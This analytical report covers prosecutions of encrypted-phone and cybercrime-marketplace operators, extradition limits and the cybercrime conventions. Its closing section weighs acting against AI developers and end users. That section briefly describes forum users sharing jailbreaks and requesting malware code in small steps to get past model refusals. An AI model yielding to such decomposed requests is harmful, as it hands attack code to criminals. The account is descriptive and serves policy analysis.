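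The courts had reason to worry that Herdman would leave, because he is Canadian and the man accused alongside him has stayed out of reach in Canada. But that was as true in 2025 as in 2021, and in 2025 the judges released him for a small fraction of the bail the prosecutor had suggested. Herdman thinks the decisive factor was the time he had already served.

Ramos went from arrest to sentence in under 15 months because he pleaded guilty. Herdman spent more than three times as long in prison before any court had considered whether he was guilty. If the court acquits him, he can get at most compensation. If it convicts him, the four years will probably count towards his sentence, and he may already have served much of it. Herdman did not run the company, but he was the one the police could find.

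The trial was set for November 2026 before a special court of five judges and could last up to three months. Even if it started on time, a verdict might not come until early 2027, and none is on public record. French courts can try people in their absence, so Eap could in principle be judged without leaving Canada.

### The dispute over the hacked messages

France justified both hacks as investigations of the people running the networks, but the data was far more useful against the networks' customers, most of whom lived outside France. Other countries requested the data, usually through a European Investigation Order, a standard form that authorities in one EU state use to ask another to gather or hand over evidence.

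Courts generally admitted the messages. British law bars prosecutors from using messages that police intercept in transit, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the ban did not apply to EncroChat messages because the software used to collect them had copied them from storage on the phones. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted EncroChat evidence in 2022.

In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on EncroChat in a case known as *M.N.* It held that a prosecutor may request evidence that another member state already has without a judge's approval, if a prosecutor could do the same in a domestic case. It also held that a state must notify another when it intercepts the phones of people there, and that a criminal court must disregard evidence the defendant cannot comment on effectively if that evidence is likely to weigh heavily on the verdict.

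The ruling left one gap, which affected a man prosecuted in Germany. German authorities asked France for data in July 2020 and received his Sky ECC messages in August 2022. Police detained him that October on suspicion of drug trafficking. German judges would not review what French police had done in France, so in February 2024 his lawyers asked the Paris Court of Appeal to annul the interception. In June the court refused to hear him because he was not a party to any French case.

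Three months later the European Court of Human Rights dismissed a complaint by two people in Britain about EncroChat evidence because they had not first gone to the French courts. Foreign defendants were therefore expected to seek a remedy in France that a French court had just ruled out.

The German case reached France's highest court, the Cour de cassation. In September 2025, that court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether EU law permits the French rule, under which France can hand over evidence while giving the person it is used against no way to challenge it in France (Case C-625/25).

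#### What prosecutors and governments argue

The main argument for the present system is that EU states agreed to trust each other's investigations, so that a court in Hamburg would not have to decide whether a gendarme in Lille had the right warrant. Without this rule, defendants could make trial courts across Europe re-examine the same French operation, and those courts might reach opposite conclusions.

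The Swedish government told the Court of Justice that the German trial court's review already protects the defendant, and that France need not offer him a further remedy if French law provides none in a purely French case. The Czech and French governments also oppose a new remedy, according to the Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026). The Joint Defense Team is a group of lawyers whose founders brought this case, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its summary of the positions taken is easy to check.

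Prosecutors can also point out that the police could not have picked individual targets in advance, because the phones carried no names and the servers mixed everyone's traffic. Once investigators had grounds to believe that a network mainly served criminals, they could collect either everything or nothing.

#### What the defence argues

Defence lawyers call this mass surveillance. Christian Lödden, who represents the man in the German case, told Computer Weekly that police had swept up 170,000 devices without concrete suspicion against individual users, "like fishing with dynamite". Any EncroChat or Sky customer with a legitimate reason for privacy lost it too.

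They also say that France never told other countries that it was intercepting phones on their territory. In June 2025 the Cour de cassation confirmed that France must notify those countries, and that courts could exclude evidence if it had not. Justus Reisinger, another of the lawyers, concludes that a French court would almost certainly declare the Sky evidence unlawful once it agreed to review it. That is too confident, because the Court of Justice in *M.N.* required courts to exclude evidence only when the defendant can't answer it effectively. A French judge could find a breach of the notification rule and still admit the messages.

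Another complaint is that the messages may be unreliable. In an Italian case, the defence had received only spreadsheets of messages, with gaps in the sequence and missing metadata about when and from where each message was sent. There was no forensic copy to compare them with, and some people had shared phones, so it was unclear who had written what. French authorities have kept the technical details of the EncroChat hack secret. The objection is weaker when the messages led police to a shipment of cocaine, which corroborates them, than when the messages are the only evidence.

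#### The Italian acquittals and the adviser's opinion

In October 2026 a judge in Catanzaro, in southern Italy, excluded all the Sky ECC chats from a trial of alleged members of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia. She acquitted 34 of the 50 defendants of all charges, according to Crimesite's *Grote 'Ndrangheta-zaak in de problemen na uitsluiting SkyECC-bewijs* (2026). Those acquitted included men whom prosecutors considered leaders of the Gallace clan.

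Italy's highest court had already refused to let Italian judges examine how France collected the messages. In January 2026 the defence therefore took the unusual step of persuading the judge to send France an investigation order, asking it to preserve the French file so that the defendants could exercise their rights there. France declined, saying that the file was in no danger and that the parties could consult it, but the Italian defendants were not parties. According to Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), the judge concluded that they had no remedy in either country. Every charge that rested only on the chats then failed. The judgment is not final.

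The Court of Justice has not decided C-625/25, but its adviser, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, has given an opinion that a defendant abroad should in principle have the same chance to challenge the interception as someone on trial in France. He argues that mutual trust may excuse a German or Dutch judge from examining French police methods, but it can't mean that no judge examines them. Estonia and the European Commission had argued for the same result. Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026) notes that the court often follows such opinions but is not bound by them.

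Biondi did not say that the hack was unlawful or the messages unreliable. He also disagreed with the Catanzaro judge's remedy. He thinks France should provide a hearing and that courts elsewhere need not exclude the evidence automatically. If the court agrees, prosecutors would probably keep most of their cases while French judges worked through a long queue of applications.

It is unclear whether lawyers in such a hearing would see the technical details of the hack, what would happen if France withheld them, and whether a French finding of illegality would undo convictions abroad. The ruling may not cover many Dutch cases, because the Netherlands received much of its data as a member of a joint investigation team with France and Belgium, under partly different rules.

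France collected the data to prosecute the operators, but it had used the messages in thousands of cases against customers before it had tried any of Sky ECC's leading figures. Acquitting Herdman would not automatically make the interception illegal, because police need only suspicion to start it. But an acquittal would weaken the claim that the network itself was a criminal enterprise, which is the best justification for reading every user's messages.

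### Anom, Ghost and where the customers went

After closing Phantom Secure, the FBI tried running a network itself. The journalist Joseph Cox reported in 2019 that agents had first asked Ramos to build them a secret way into Phantom Secure, and that he had not done it. After the shutdown, a developer who had sold both Phantom Secure and Sky phones offered the FBI a new product he was working on, called Anom. The FBI paid him $120,000, plus expenses.

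Anom's software secretly sent a copy of every message to a server where investigators could read it. The developer passed the phones to resellers he knew, beginning with about 50 in Australia, and criminals recommended them to one another. In June 2021, police in more than a dozen countries revealed the operation and made over 800 arrests. By then, the FBI and its partners had collected 27 million messages from about 12,000 phones.

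The FBI could count Anom's customers, so the case gives the best available measurement of displacement. Anom had about 3,000 active users before the Sky ECC indictment of 12 March 2021 and almost 9,000 by the middle of May. The increase is a clear sign that some criminals went straight from one phone company to the next. But Sky had 170,000 devices, so even if all 6,000 newcomers had come from there, they would be less than 4 percent of its customers. Nobody counted the others, who may have chosen competitors or ordinary apps. Some had been arrested or had stopped writing things down.

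After EncroChat closed in 2020, many of its customers moved to Sky ECC, according to Europol. Later networks were smaller. Ghost, which Australian police closed in September 2024, had several thousand users worldwide and 376 phones in Australia. Matrix, which Dutch and French police shut three months later, had a few thousand users, and officers had read about 2.3 million of their messages.

Australian police say that Jay Je Yoon Jung, a 32-year-old from Sydney, created and ran Ghost. Officers altered the software updates he regularly sent out, so that customers installed police code. Police arrested him at home in the same operation as his customers, and Australia could prosecute him without extradition. It is unclear how his case ended. Police announced 51 arrests, 38 of them in Australia. The Australian arrests amount to one for every ten Ghost phones in the country, close to the share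 for EncroChat over three years.

Some customers now seem to manage without a network operator. In October 2026, Dutch police began arresting people in and around Rotterdam who used secured Google Pixel phones, according to Crimesite's *Grote politie-actie tegen Google Pixel-telefoons* (2026). Officers often took the phone and released the owner. A judge ordered a 42-year-old from Ridderkerk, reportedly a reseller, detained for 14 days on suspicion of money laundering and belonging to a criminal organisation. Most of this account comes from defence lawyers, and police have not explained the operation.

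Privacy-minded owners of Pixel phones often install GrapheneOS, a free operating system that is harder for police to break into. It is unknown whether the seized phones used it. If they did, their owners did not need a company like Sky Global, because anyone can download the system. Police can still arrest a reseller who sets up the phones, but someone else can learn to set them up in an afternoon.

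### What the operator's arrest added

None of these networks reopened under its old name. Booters returned within a day of a takedown, but a booter customer risks only the price of a subscription. Someone who discussed a cocaine shipment on a phone that the police were reading has good reason never to trust its maker again. Infiltration therefore destroyed customers' trust as well as the servers, whether or not the operator was in custody. Sky ECC closed in March 2021 even though Eap remained free.

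| Network and year of closure | What police did | Arrests of users | Operators' position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Secure, 2018 | Arrested the founder and shut the service | Few reported | Vincent Ramos sentenced to nine years |
| EncroChat, 2020 | Put software on customers' phones | About 6,500 | Paul Krusky and Seiji Godo brought to France, no reported verdict |
| Sky ECC, 2021 | Intercepted and decrypted traffic | At least hundreds | Jean-François Eap charged, in Canada at last report; Thomas Herdman on bail, trial set for November 2026 |
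| Anom, 2021 | Ran the network | More than 800 at first | The FBI was the operator; 17 alleged resellers and administrators charged |
| Ghost, 2024 | Altered software updates | 51 at first | Jay Je Yoon Jung charged in Australia, result unclear |
| Matrix, 2024 | Read messages for several months | Not known | Alleged owner facing trial in Lithuania; five others on trial in the Netherlands |

Phantom Secure was the only network in the table that police closed mainly by arresting its operator, and its closure led to the fewest known arrests of users. The FBI obtained a conviction and an $80 million forfeiture order but not the users' messages, and the users could buy another phone service.

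The Anom case shows that distributors and administrators can be prosecuted even when there is no private operator to charge. The FBI owned the network, but American prosecutors indicted 17 people who allegedly distributed or administered it. Their guilt depended on what they had agreed with one another and what they believed the phones were for, not on who owned the servers. One of them, Osemah Elhassen, was extradited from Colombia to the United States and sentenced to just over five years.

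Arresting an operator may also deter others, but there is little evidence that it does. The Matrix organisation was allegedly active from 2020, the year after a judge sentenced Ramos to nine years in prison, and Ghost kept selling phones until 2024. The sentence might still have discouraged some people from entering the business, but nobody can count them.

It is also hard to show that any of this reduced the crimes that customers were planning. Police say that messages from these networks let them prevent killings, which is plausible and would justify a good deal. The effect on drug supply is less clear. Belgian customs seized about 90 tonnes of cocaine at the port of Antwerp in 2021, the year Sky ECC closed, and about 116 tonnes in 2023. Seizures can rise because officers have better information or because traffickers send more, so these figures don't show whether the closure reduced trafficking.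 But they give no sign that traffickers found it difficult to organise shipments without Sky.

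## Where operators could be reached, and where they could not

Thomas Herdman, who distributed Sky ECC phones, travelled to Madrid and then spent four years in French custody. Jean-François Eap, the company's founder, stayed in Canada and kept running businesses. The other cases are similar. Whether an operator stood trial depended more on which country he was in when police came for him than on how much harm his service did.

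The table covers only men whom the authorities, or a company suing them, have identified, so it makes prosecutors look more successful than they are. The time to court runs from the first publicly dated step in the investigation to the man's first appearance in a court of the state that charged him, so the true time may be longer.

| Operator and service | Home | Arrested in | Charged by | Years to court | Result |
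|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yurii Nazarenko, OnlyFake | Ukraine | Romania | United States | 1.3 | Guilty plea, about 12 months |
| Abdellah Belmili, Market0day and Spoxy | Algeria (citizenship) | Spain | United States | 5.8 | In custody in June 2026, not convicted |
| Ardit Kutleshi, Rydox | Kosovo | Kosovo | United States | Not known | Guilty plea, sentencing due February 2027 |
| Jetmir Kutleshi, Rydox | Kosovo | Kosovo | United States | Not known | Guilty plea, time served, deported |
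| "E.A.", OLVX | North Macedonia | North Macedonia | North Macedonia | Not known | Accused, not convicted |
| Vincent Ramos, Phantom Secure | Canada | United States | United States | Not known | Guilty plea, nine years |
| Thomas Herdman, Sky ECC | Canada (lived in France) | Spain | United States and France | 2.0 | On bail, trial set for November 2026 |
| Jean-François Eap, Sky ECC | Canada | No arrest reported | United States and France | None after 7.5 | Charged |
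| Okitipi Samuel, RaccoonO365 | Nigeria | Nigeria | Nigeria | Not known | Accused, no trial reported |
| Zak Coyne, LabHost | Britain | Britain | Britain | Not known | Guilty plea, eight and a half years |
| Seller of AI abuse images | Denmark | Denmark | Denmark | About 1 | 18 months |
| Ricardo Colli, Securityhide | Brazil | No arrest reported | United States | None | Charged |
| Zahid Hasan, TechTreek | Bangladesh | No arrest reported | United States | None | Charged |
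| Arian Yadegarnia, Storm-2139 | Iran (apparent) | No arrest reported | Nobody; Microsoft sued | None | No judgment reported |

Police arrested ten men, six of them in their own countries. Kosovo extradited two of those six, and the other four faced charges at home.

### Three marketplaces

Abdellah Belmili, an Algerian citizen known online as SPOX, was the operator who took the longest to bring to court. The FBI's office in Buffalo, New York, learned of his alleged marketplace, market0day.com, in September 2020, and agents made test purchases that December, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Algerian man arrested, extradited to the United States*. They received a login to a mail server and a phishing kit that imitated JP Morgan Chase. They paid for access to a website's control panel but never received it. Other customers also complained about missing goods. Belmili allegedly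 replied that he no longer ran the site, and advertised a new one, spoxy.us.

Investigators seem to have had less trouble identifying him than reaching him. SC Media's *Algerian man extradited from Spain, charged with running cybercrime operation* (2026) reports that early versions of his kits allegedly had his personal information in the code. But he first appeared in court in Buffalo on 22 June 2026, four days after Spain extradited him and five years and nine months after the FBI heard of his site. The United States has no extradition treaty with Algeria, and Algerian law forbids the surrender of citizens. The most likely explanation for the delay is that prosecutors could not reach him until he was in Spain, though they have not said so.

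The delay probably cost victims money. Prosecutors say about $900,000 went into an account he controlled between January 2020 and January 2023. If the money arrived at a steady rate, about $600,000 of it came in after the agents made their purchases. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of New York is prosecuting him for conspiracy to commit bank fraud, which carries up to 30 years in prison.

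For nearly a decade, Rydox sold stolen Social Security numbers and logins, along with manuals for making scam pages. Police in Kosovo arrested the brothers Ardit and Jetmir Kutleshi on 12 December 2024 at the United States' request, according to A2 News' *Two Kosovo citizens extradited to the US, charged with fraud*, and Kosovo extradited both in 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice gave the case to its computer crime section and to federal prosecutors in western Pennsylvania. Malaysian police seized several of the site's servers, and Albanian police arrested a third person.

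Jetmir pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to time served. The United States deported him in December 2025, about a year after his arrest. Ardit pleaded guilty in September 2026 to aggravated identity theft, which carries at least two years in prison, and money laundering, which carries up to 20 (Greig, *Rydox cybercriminal marketplace operator pleads guilty following co-conspirator brothers's deportation*). The site had made $232,000 from about 7,600 sales. Bringing the brothers to court took two extraditions and the police of four countries. Jetmir spent about as long in custody as Nazarenko did before his sentence.

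North Macedonia, which borders Kosovo, is handling a similar case itself. The OLVX marketplace had sold stolen data and hacking tools since July 2023. In April 2026 police searched the home of its alleged administrator, a 20-year-old Macedonian citizen whom officials call E.A., and arrested him. The interior ministry's cybercrime department filed charges in October, according to Republika English's *Macedonian police and FBI caught an online scammer operating from Tetovo* (2026). Kapko (2026), in *Authorities charge alleged OLVX cybercrime marketplace operator in North Macedonia*, lists the accusations as computer fraud, misuse of personal data, and the production and distribution of child sexual abuse material. The ministry's filing is a criminal complaint, so the public prosecutor still has to decide whether to indict him, and any trial will take place in North Macedonia.

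The FBI supplied intelligence, and there is no report that the United States asked for E.A.'s extradition. The size of the business does not explain why he stayed while the Kutleshis were extradited to Pennsylvania. OLVX sold more than $500,000 worth of goods, over twice as much as Rydox, in about a third of the time. Kosovo may be an unusually willing partner. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it also extradited a man whom prosecutors in Florida call the lead administrator of BlackDB, another marketplace for stolen logins, and he appeared in court in Tampa in May 2025.

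### What stops an extradition

Brazil's constitution forbids the extradition of native-born citizens, which protects Ricardo Colli, the alleged booter operator, as long as he stays there. Brazil has joined the Budapest Convention, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025), so if it refused to extradite him, the United States could ask it to consider prosecuting him itself. There is no public sign that the United States has requested either.

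Other countries do surrender their nationals. In August 2023 a grand jury in Salt Lake City indicted Alex Rodrigo Valenzuela Monje, a Chilean accused of trafficking in data from over 26,000 credit cards. Chile's Supreme Court approved his extradition, and he arrived in February 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chilean National Extradited to U.S. to Face Financial Fraud Crimes*. Even with a cooperative government, extradition took two and a half years from the indictment.

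Zahid Hasan, accused of selling passport templates, lives in Bangladesh, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Police in Dhaka worked with the FBI on his case, but prosecutors have reported no arrest. Without a treaty, a government can hand someone over if its own law allows it, but it has no duty to. Ukraine has no extradition treaty with the United States either, so Nazarenko would have been much harder to reach at home than he was in Romania, which has one.

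Double criminality blocks an extradition when the other country has no matching offence. In 2000 Philippine prosecutors dropped their case against Onel de Guzman, the suspected author of the ILOVEYOU computer worm, because the country had no law against what he had done, which also meant he could not face trial in the United States. Most countries now outlaw hacking, but few have a specific offence of running a crime service. For example, American prosecutors accuse Eap, who is in Canada, of racketeering, and Canada has no identical offence. A Canadian judge would look at the conduct and decide whether selling phones as he allegedly did amounts to helping drug traffickers under Canadian law. The French offence of supplying undeclared encryption, one of the charges against Herdman, has no obvious Canadian equivalent. It is unclear whether the United States or France has asked Canada to hand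 Eap over.

Some governments will not cooperate, whatever the law says. The United States has no extradition treaty with Iran, where Yadegarnia apparently lives, or with China, where the Lighthouse and Darcula phishing groups are allegedly based. Russia's constitution forbids the surrender of its citizens. A government that refuses to surrender a suspect is also unlikely to send server records or bank details, so prosecutors may lack the evidence they need even if he later travels somewhere he can be arrested.

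More than one state can also have a claim to try the same suspect. Joseph O'Connor, a British hacker who did not run a crime service, argued that Spain should try him because the servers he had used were there. Spain in English (2023) reports that the Spanish court disagreed and sent him to the United States, where the evidence and any damage were. The United States also sought Herdman, but Spain surrendered him to France, and no American court has tried him.

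### What the two conventions provide

The Budapest Convention and the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime are both meant to remove some of these obstacles. The comparison below uses the text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025).

| Subject | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Tools made for crime | Members must outlaw selling tools made primarily for attacks on computers and data, but may opt out of most of this | Almost the same wording and the same opt-out |
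| Fraud | Covers loss caused by altering data or interfering with a computer | Also covers deceiving a person online |
| Jurisdiction | Crimes on a member's territory; crimes by its nationals abroad, with an opt-out | Crimes on its territory; a member may add crimes by or against its nationals, or against the state |
| Double criminality | The offence must carry at least a one-year maximum in both states | The offence must be a crime in both states, but a state may waive this if its law allows |
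| No extradition treaty | A member may use the convention as the legal basis | The same, but a state that requires a treaty must declare whether it will do so |
| Refusal to surrender a national | The case goes to home prosecutors on request | The same, "without undue delay"; a state may also surrender him on condition that he serves his sentence at home |
| Moving a trial to another state | No provision | Members must consider it |

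The UN cybercrime convention adds less against crime services than its length suggests. Its offence of selling criminal tools leaves out forgery software, as the Budapest Convention's does. Its wider fraud offence is more useful because it covers a customer who tricks people with a phishing page. Members must also punish anyone who intentionally takes part in the fraud, which could include the seller of the phishing kit.

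The convention's offence of sharing intimate images without consent would probably not cover a nudify site. The convention defines such an image as a recording that was private when someone made it, and a fake nude does not record a private moment. Members may also limit the offence on child abuse material to images of existing people, which would exclude most of what the Danish seller made.

Neither convention compels a state to extradite anyone, since both let the requested state refuse on grounds in its own law. The Council of Europe convention is probably most valuable for evidence, because a member must be able to freeze data for another member even when the conduct is not a crime in both countries. The Council of Europe's *North Macedonia* (2026) credits these powers with securing a server database of more than 2,600 customer accounts and 1,500 vendor accounts in the OLVX case. Kapko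 gives 1,500 as the number of sets of stolen credentials, so one of the two sources has probably mislabelled the figure. According to the Cybercrime Convention Committee, a further protocol on electronic evidence had four ratifications in June 2026 and needs five to take effect.

The Budapest Convention has been in force since 2004. Its UN counterpart was still not in force in early December 2026, when 96 states had signed it and three had ratified it, out of the 40 it needs (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Azerbaijan ratified it on 15 April 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*), and Vietnam followed two days later. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, the Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, predicted that the 40 ratifications should not take long. The treaty takes effect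 90 days after the fortieth, so it cannot apply before March 2027 even if 37 more states ratify at once.

The United States has not signed the convention, and in October 2025 a State Department spokesperson told The Record that the government was still reviewing it. The convention would therefore not help American prosecutors, who charged nine of the 14 men in the table. Vietnam, where one of the Storm-2139 defendants apparently lives, has also declared that it will use the convention for extradition only with states that do the same.

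### The dispute over the UN convention

Russia proposed the convention, and its critics fear that governments will use it against dissidents abroad. Techdirt's *UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2024) calls it a "Trojan Horse" for transnational repression and points out that any government with adequate legal protections could already join the Budapest Convention. The UN convention requires members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that can jail its critics for four years could therefore ask another country for their emails.

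Defenders of the treaty reply that a country may refuse a request when the conduct is not a crime under its own law, or when it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. This second ground also applies to extradition. Another clause rules out reading the convention as permission to suppress human rights. These protections should work reasonably well when a repressive government sends a request to a court in Oslo, but they do little when it sends one to another repressive government, because refusal is optional.

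Before the UN treaty was final, the think tank CEPA objected that it lacked the due-process requirements of the Budapest Convention. The final text requires safeguards, including independent review and the right to a remedy, but leaves their content largely to each member's law, much as Budapest does. The treaties differ more in who can join. Countries outside the Council of Europe need an invitation to join Budapest, while Iran and North Korea have signed the UN treaty.

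Technology companies objected to secrecy. Nick Ashton-Hart, who led an industry delegation at the negotiations, told the Lawfare podcast that the UN convention was "really a secret data access system". Members do have to be able to order a company to keep a data request confidential. The Budapest Convention contains the same rule, so the objection applies to both treaties, but it matters more under the UN one because of the governments that may send requests.

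Supporters also say that democratic states won the main argument. Russia, China and Iran wanted offences covering extremist speech, but the final text has none, as the legal forum Just Security points out. That could change, because a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating a protocol with additional offences. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia has put forward offences of extremism and the criminal use of AI, plus a catch-all for other harmful acts online. China wants to punish people who deliberately spread false information with AI. It also suggests liability for firms that supply advertising, technical support or payment services if they "should have known" that criminals were using them. Both conventions currently require intent, so a "should have known" rule would make it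 much easier to convict firms that supply a crime service, along with honest but careless ones.

Britain wants states to show first that the convention is insufficient and that no other treaty fills the gap. The European Union wants any new offence to be narrow, and Norway opposes new offences where the use of computers makes no real difference to the crime. These tests are sensible, but Anjum and Abdalla note the more basic problem that states are proposing to extend a treaty nobody has yet used. States have also failed to agree on how far outside groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee the treaty.

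It is also unclear whether the treaty would make Russia more helpful. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that the Russian government plans to put the treaty before parliament by the end of 2026 and ratify it with reservations. Other members could then raise Russia's refusals at the treaty's regular conference, according to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*, but that process is meant to encourage cooperation and carries no penalties.

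### When extradition fails

The most effective alternative has been to wait until the operator travels. This allowed Romania to detain Nazarenko and American police to arrest Ramos without asking Canada. Spain has made several such arrests, including those of Belmili and Herdman. It also detained Alexandru Habasescu, a Moldovan accused of helping to run a marketplace called xDedic, and extradited him to Florida, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Moldovan National And Technical Mastermind Of xDedic Marketplace Extradited From Spain*.

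Waiting works best if the suspect does not know about the charges. Prosecutors have kept the name of one booter defendant in Alaska sealed, but they have published their charges against Colli and Hasan, who now know they could be arrested if they travel abroad. Publicity may scare off customers and other operators, but it also makes a later arrest less likely. While the police wait, the service can keep selling, as Belmili's allegedly did.

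A trial at home avoids a fight over extradition. It suits a case like OLVX, where the suspect, his devices and the police are all in one country. But the state with most of the victims has no control over the charges, the pace or the sentence. Israel gave the owners of vDOS six months of community service, while an American judge sentenced Matthew Gatrel to two years in prison over a booter with far fewer recorded attacks. In Nigeria, no trial of Samuel has been reported a year after his arrest. A home trial also requires a willing government, so it doesn't help with an operator whom the local police prefer to leave alone.

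Authorities can seize a service's domains without arresting anyone or going through a foreign court, but the operator is still free to reopen the service, as happened with about half of the booters seized in December 2022.

A government can also impose sanctions, which freeze a person's or company's property in its country and forbid its citizens to do business with them. American sanctions reach further, because foreign banks and cryptocurrency exchanges often comply for fear of losing access to the United States. In July 2025 the U.S. Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to cybercriminals. That November it sanctioned a British company that it said Aeza was using to move its network and evade the first sanctions. Sanctions are better suited to suppliers like Aeza, which need banks and business partners, than to a booter operator who takes $20 payments in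 cryptocurrency and may own nothing in America. Sanctions also do not put anyone in prison, and a government must be able to name the target before it can impose them.

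## Operators, model developers or end users: which target limits misuse best

Authorities will never be able to reach some operators, so they may do better to act against the developer of the AI model a service uses, or the end users who buy from it. The table compares these targets on five tests. It splits developers into two groups because a company that runs a model on its own servers has far more control over it than one that publishes the model's files.

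| Test | Operator | Developer that runs its own model | Developer of an open-weight model | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone identify the target? | Often, but it can take years | Yes, and the developer only has to spot an account, not a person | Yes | Usually only from an operator's records |
| How much does one action remove? | A whole service, sometimes with its resellers | One network of accounts, or one kind of request for everybody | Some of the model's skill, and only before release | One customer |
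| How fast does a replacement appear? | Within days for most booters that return; no phone network reopened | As soon as the user opens or buys another account | At once, if a rival model is as good | New customers keep arriving |
| What lawful use is lost? | Little, except on phone networks | Some, when safeguards block honest users | Some, mostly for security testers | Almost none |
| Whose law applies? | The operator's country and the victims' countries | The company's own terms, worldwide | The developer's country, which may be China | The customer's own country |

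An operator is the best target when the service depends on something hard to rebuild. A developer that runs its own model can act fastest, but its bans are the easiest to get around. End users are worth pursuing mainly because an operator's records make it easy to contact thousands of them.

### Operators: few suppliers behind many sites

Prosecuting operators makes most sense when many small shops depend on a few large suppliers. This can happen because a supplier has to write the software, find the servers and earn a reputation, but can then add customers at almost no cost. Booters fit this description, with two sites reporting over half of all attacks.

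Activity on fraud forums also looks concentrated. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the Tor network. They sorted the communities into six stages of a fraud, from hacking tools to money laundering. The 8.8 percent of users who were active in three or more stages wrote 48.4 percent of the posts and comments. The 89 accounts active from the early stages to laundering wrote 6.8 percent.

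Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that the police could use such findings to choose their targets. But people who write a lot don't necessarily supply a lot, and the researchers left out the channels where marketplaces deal with customers. The users who spanned several stages were active for a median of only 206 days, and even a fast cybercrime case often takes a year or more, so many of them would have left before a prosecutor was ready. The 89 heaviest users are better targets because they were active for a median of over two years.

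How much an arrest limits misuse depends partly on what the operator's customers were paying for. The usual objection is that an arrest hands them to rivals, and a competitor can replace a booter the same afternoon. But a phone network's customers were paying for trust, which is harder for a rival to replace.

The case for pursuing operators would be much weaker if police arrested a dominant supplier and kept its service closed, but misuse still returned to its old level within weeks. The December 2022 booter seizures did not test this, because the two largest booters survived them.

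### What a developer can see and stop

A developer that runs its own model can act against people no court could reach, by linking accounts that behave alike and closing them together. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, a count that includes state surveillance and propaganda as well as crime. OpenAI needed no treaty or foreign police force to ban the fraud networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that its *Scam operations* (2025) describes.

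A ban does more harm to a criminal operation that relies heavily on the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. Its members prompted ChatGPT by hand for some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. Talking to victims is most of the work in a romance scam, so losing the accounts would hurt the network. A ban would have done little to OnlyFake, which mostly filled in templates.

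In *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that 560 of these users (67 percent) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into.

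The share of users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. The researchers studied only accounts they had enough detail about, so some of the rise may come from better detection. Still, there is no sign in these figures that a year of bans discouraged the more capable offenders.

People banned from an AI service often come back. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the users behind a likely Russian influence operation had returned after a ban and were using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has found attackers who open accounts automatically and pool many of them behind a relay, so losing one account hardly interrupts them.

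Others use someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders whom the company suspects of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. They took an AI access key from one victim's systems and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. As with Storm-2139, the developer sees a paying customer, and closing the account cuts off the victim as well as the thief.

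Prices could show whether these controls work, because effective controls should make misuse more expensive. SecurityBrief US reports that Google found average underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Bans could have caused the increase by making accounts scarce, but Google attributes it to higher demand from criminals.

The evidence is better for safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues found that users of cybercrime forums at first shared working jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its refusals) quite easily. After late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards add enough trouble and cost to keep many schemes from growing, even though a determined person can get round them.

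Users can get around a developer's safeguards by splitting a request into smaller ones. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, Russian-language users who could not get malware by asking for it directly requested the code in small steps. A developer cannot refuse every innocent-looking step without refusing ordinary programmers too. Lawful use is also common. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them, although this is the upper limit of the company's own estimate.

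The case for relying on developers would weaken if forum users stopped complaining about safeguards, or if stolen accounts became cheap again while misuse continued. Developers' own reports aren't enough to judge this, because a company can count only the misuse it notices.

### Taking hacking out of a model

A developer can also change what a model learns, as the Beijing company Moonshot did before it released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to fears that more autonomous AI will make hacking much easier.

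Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also trained a version with that material included, to compare the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent.

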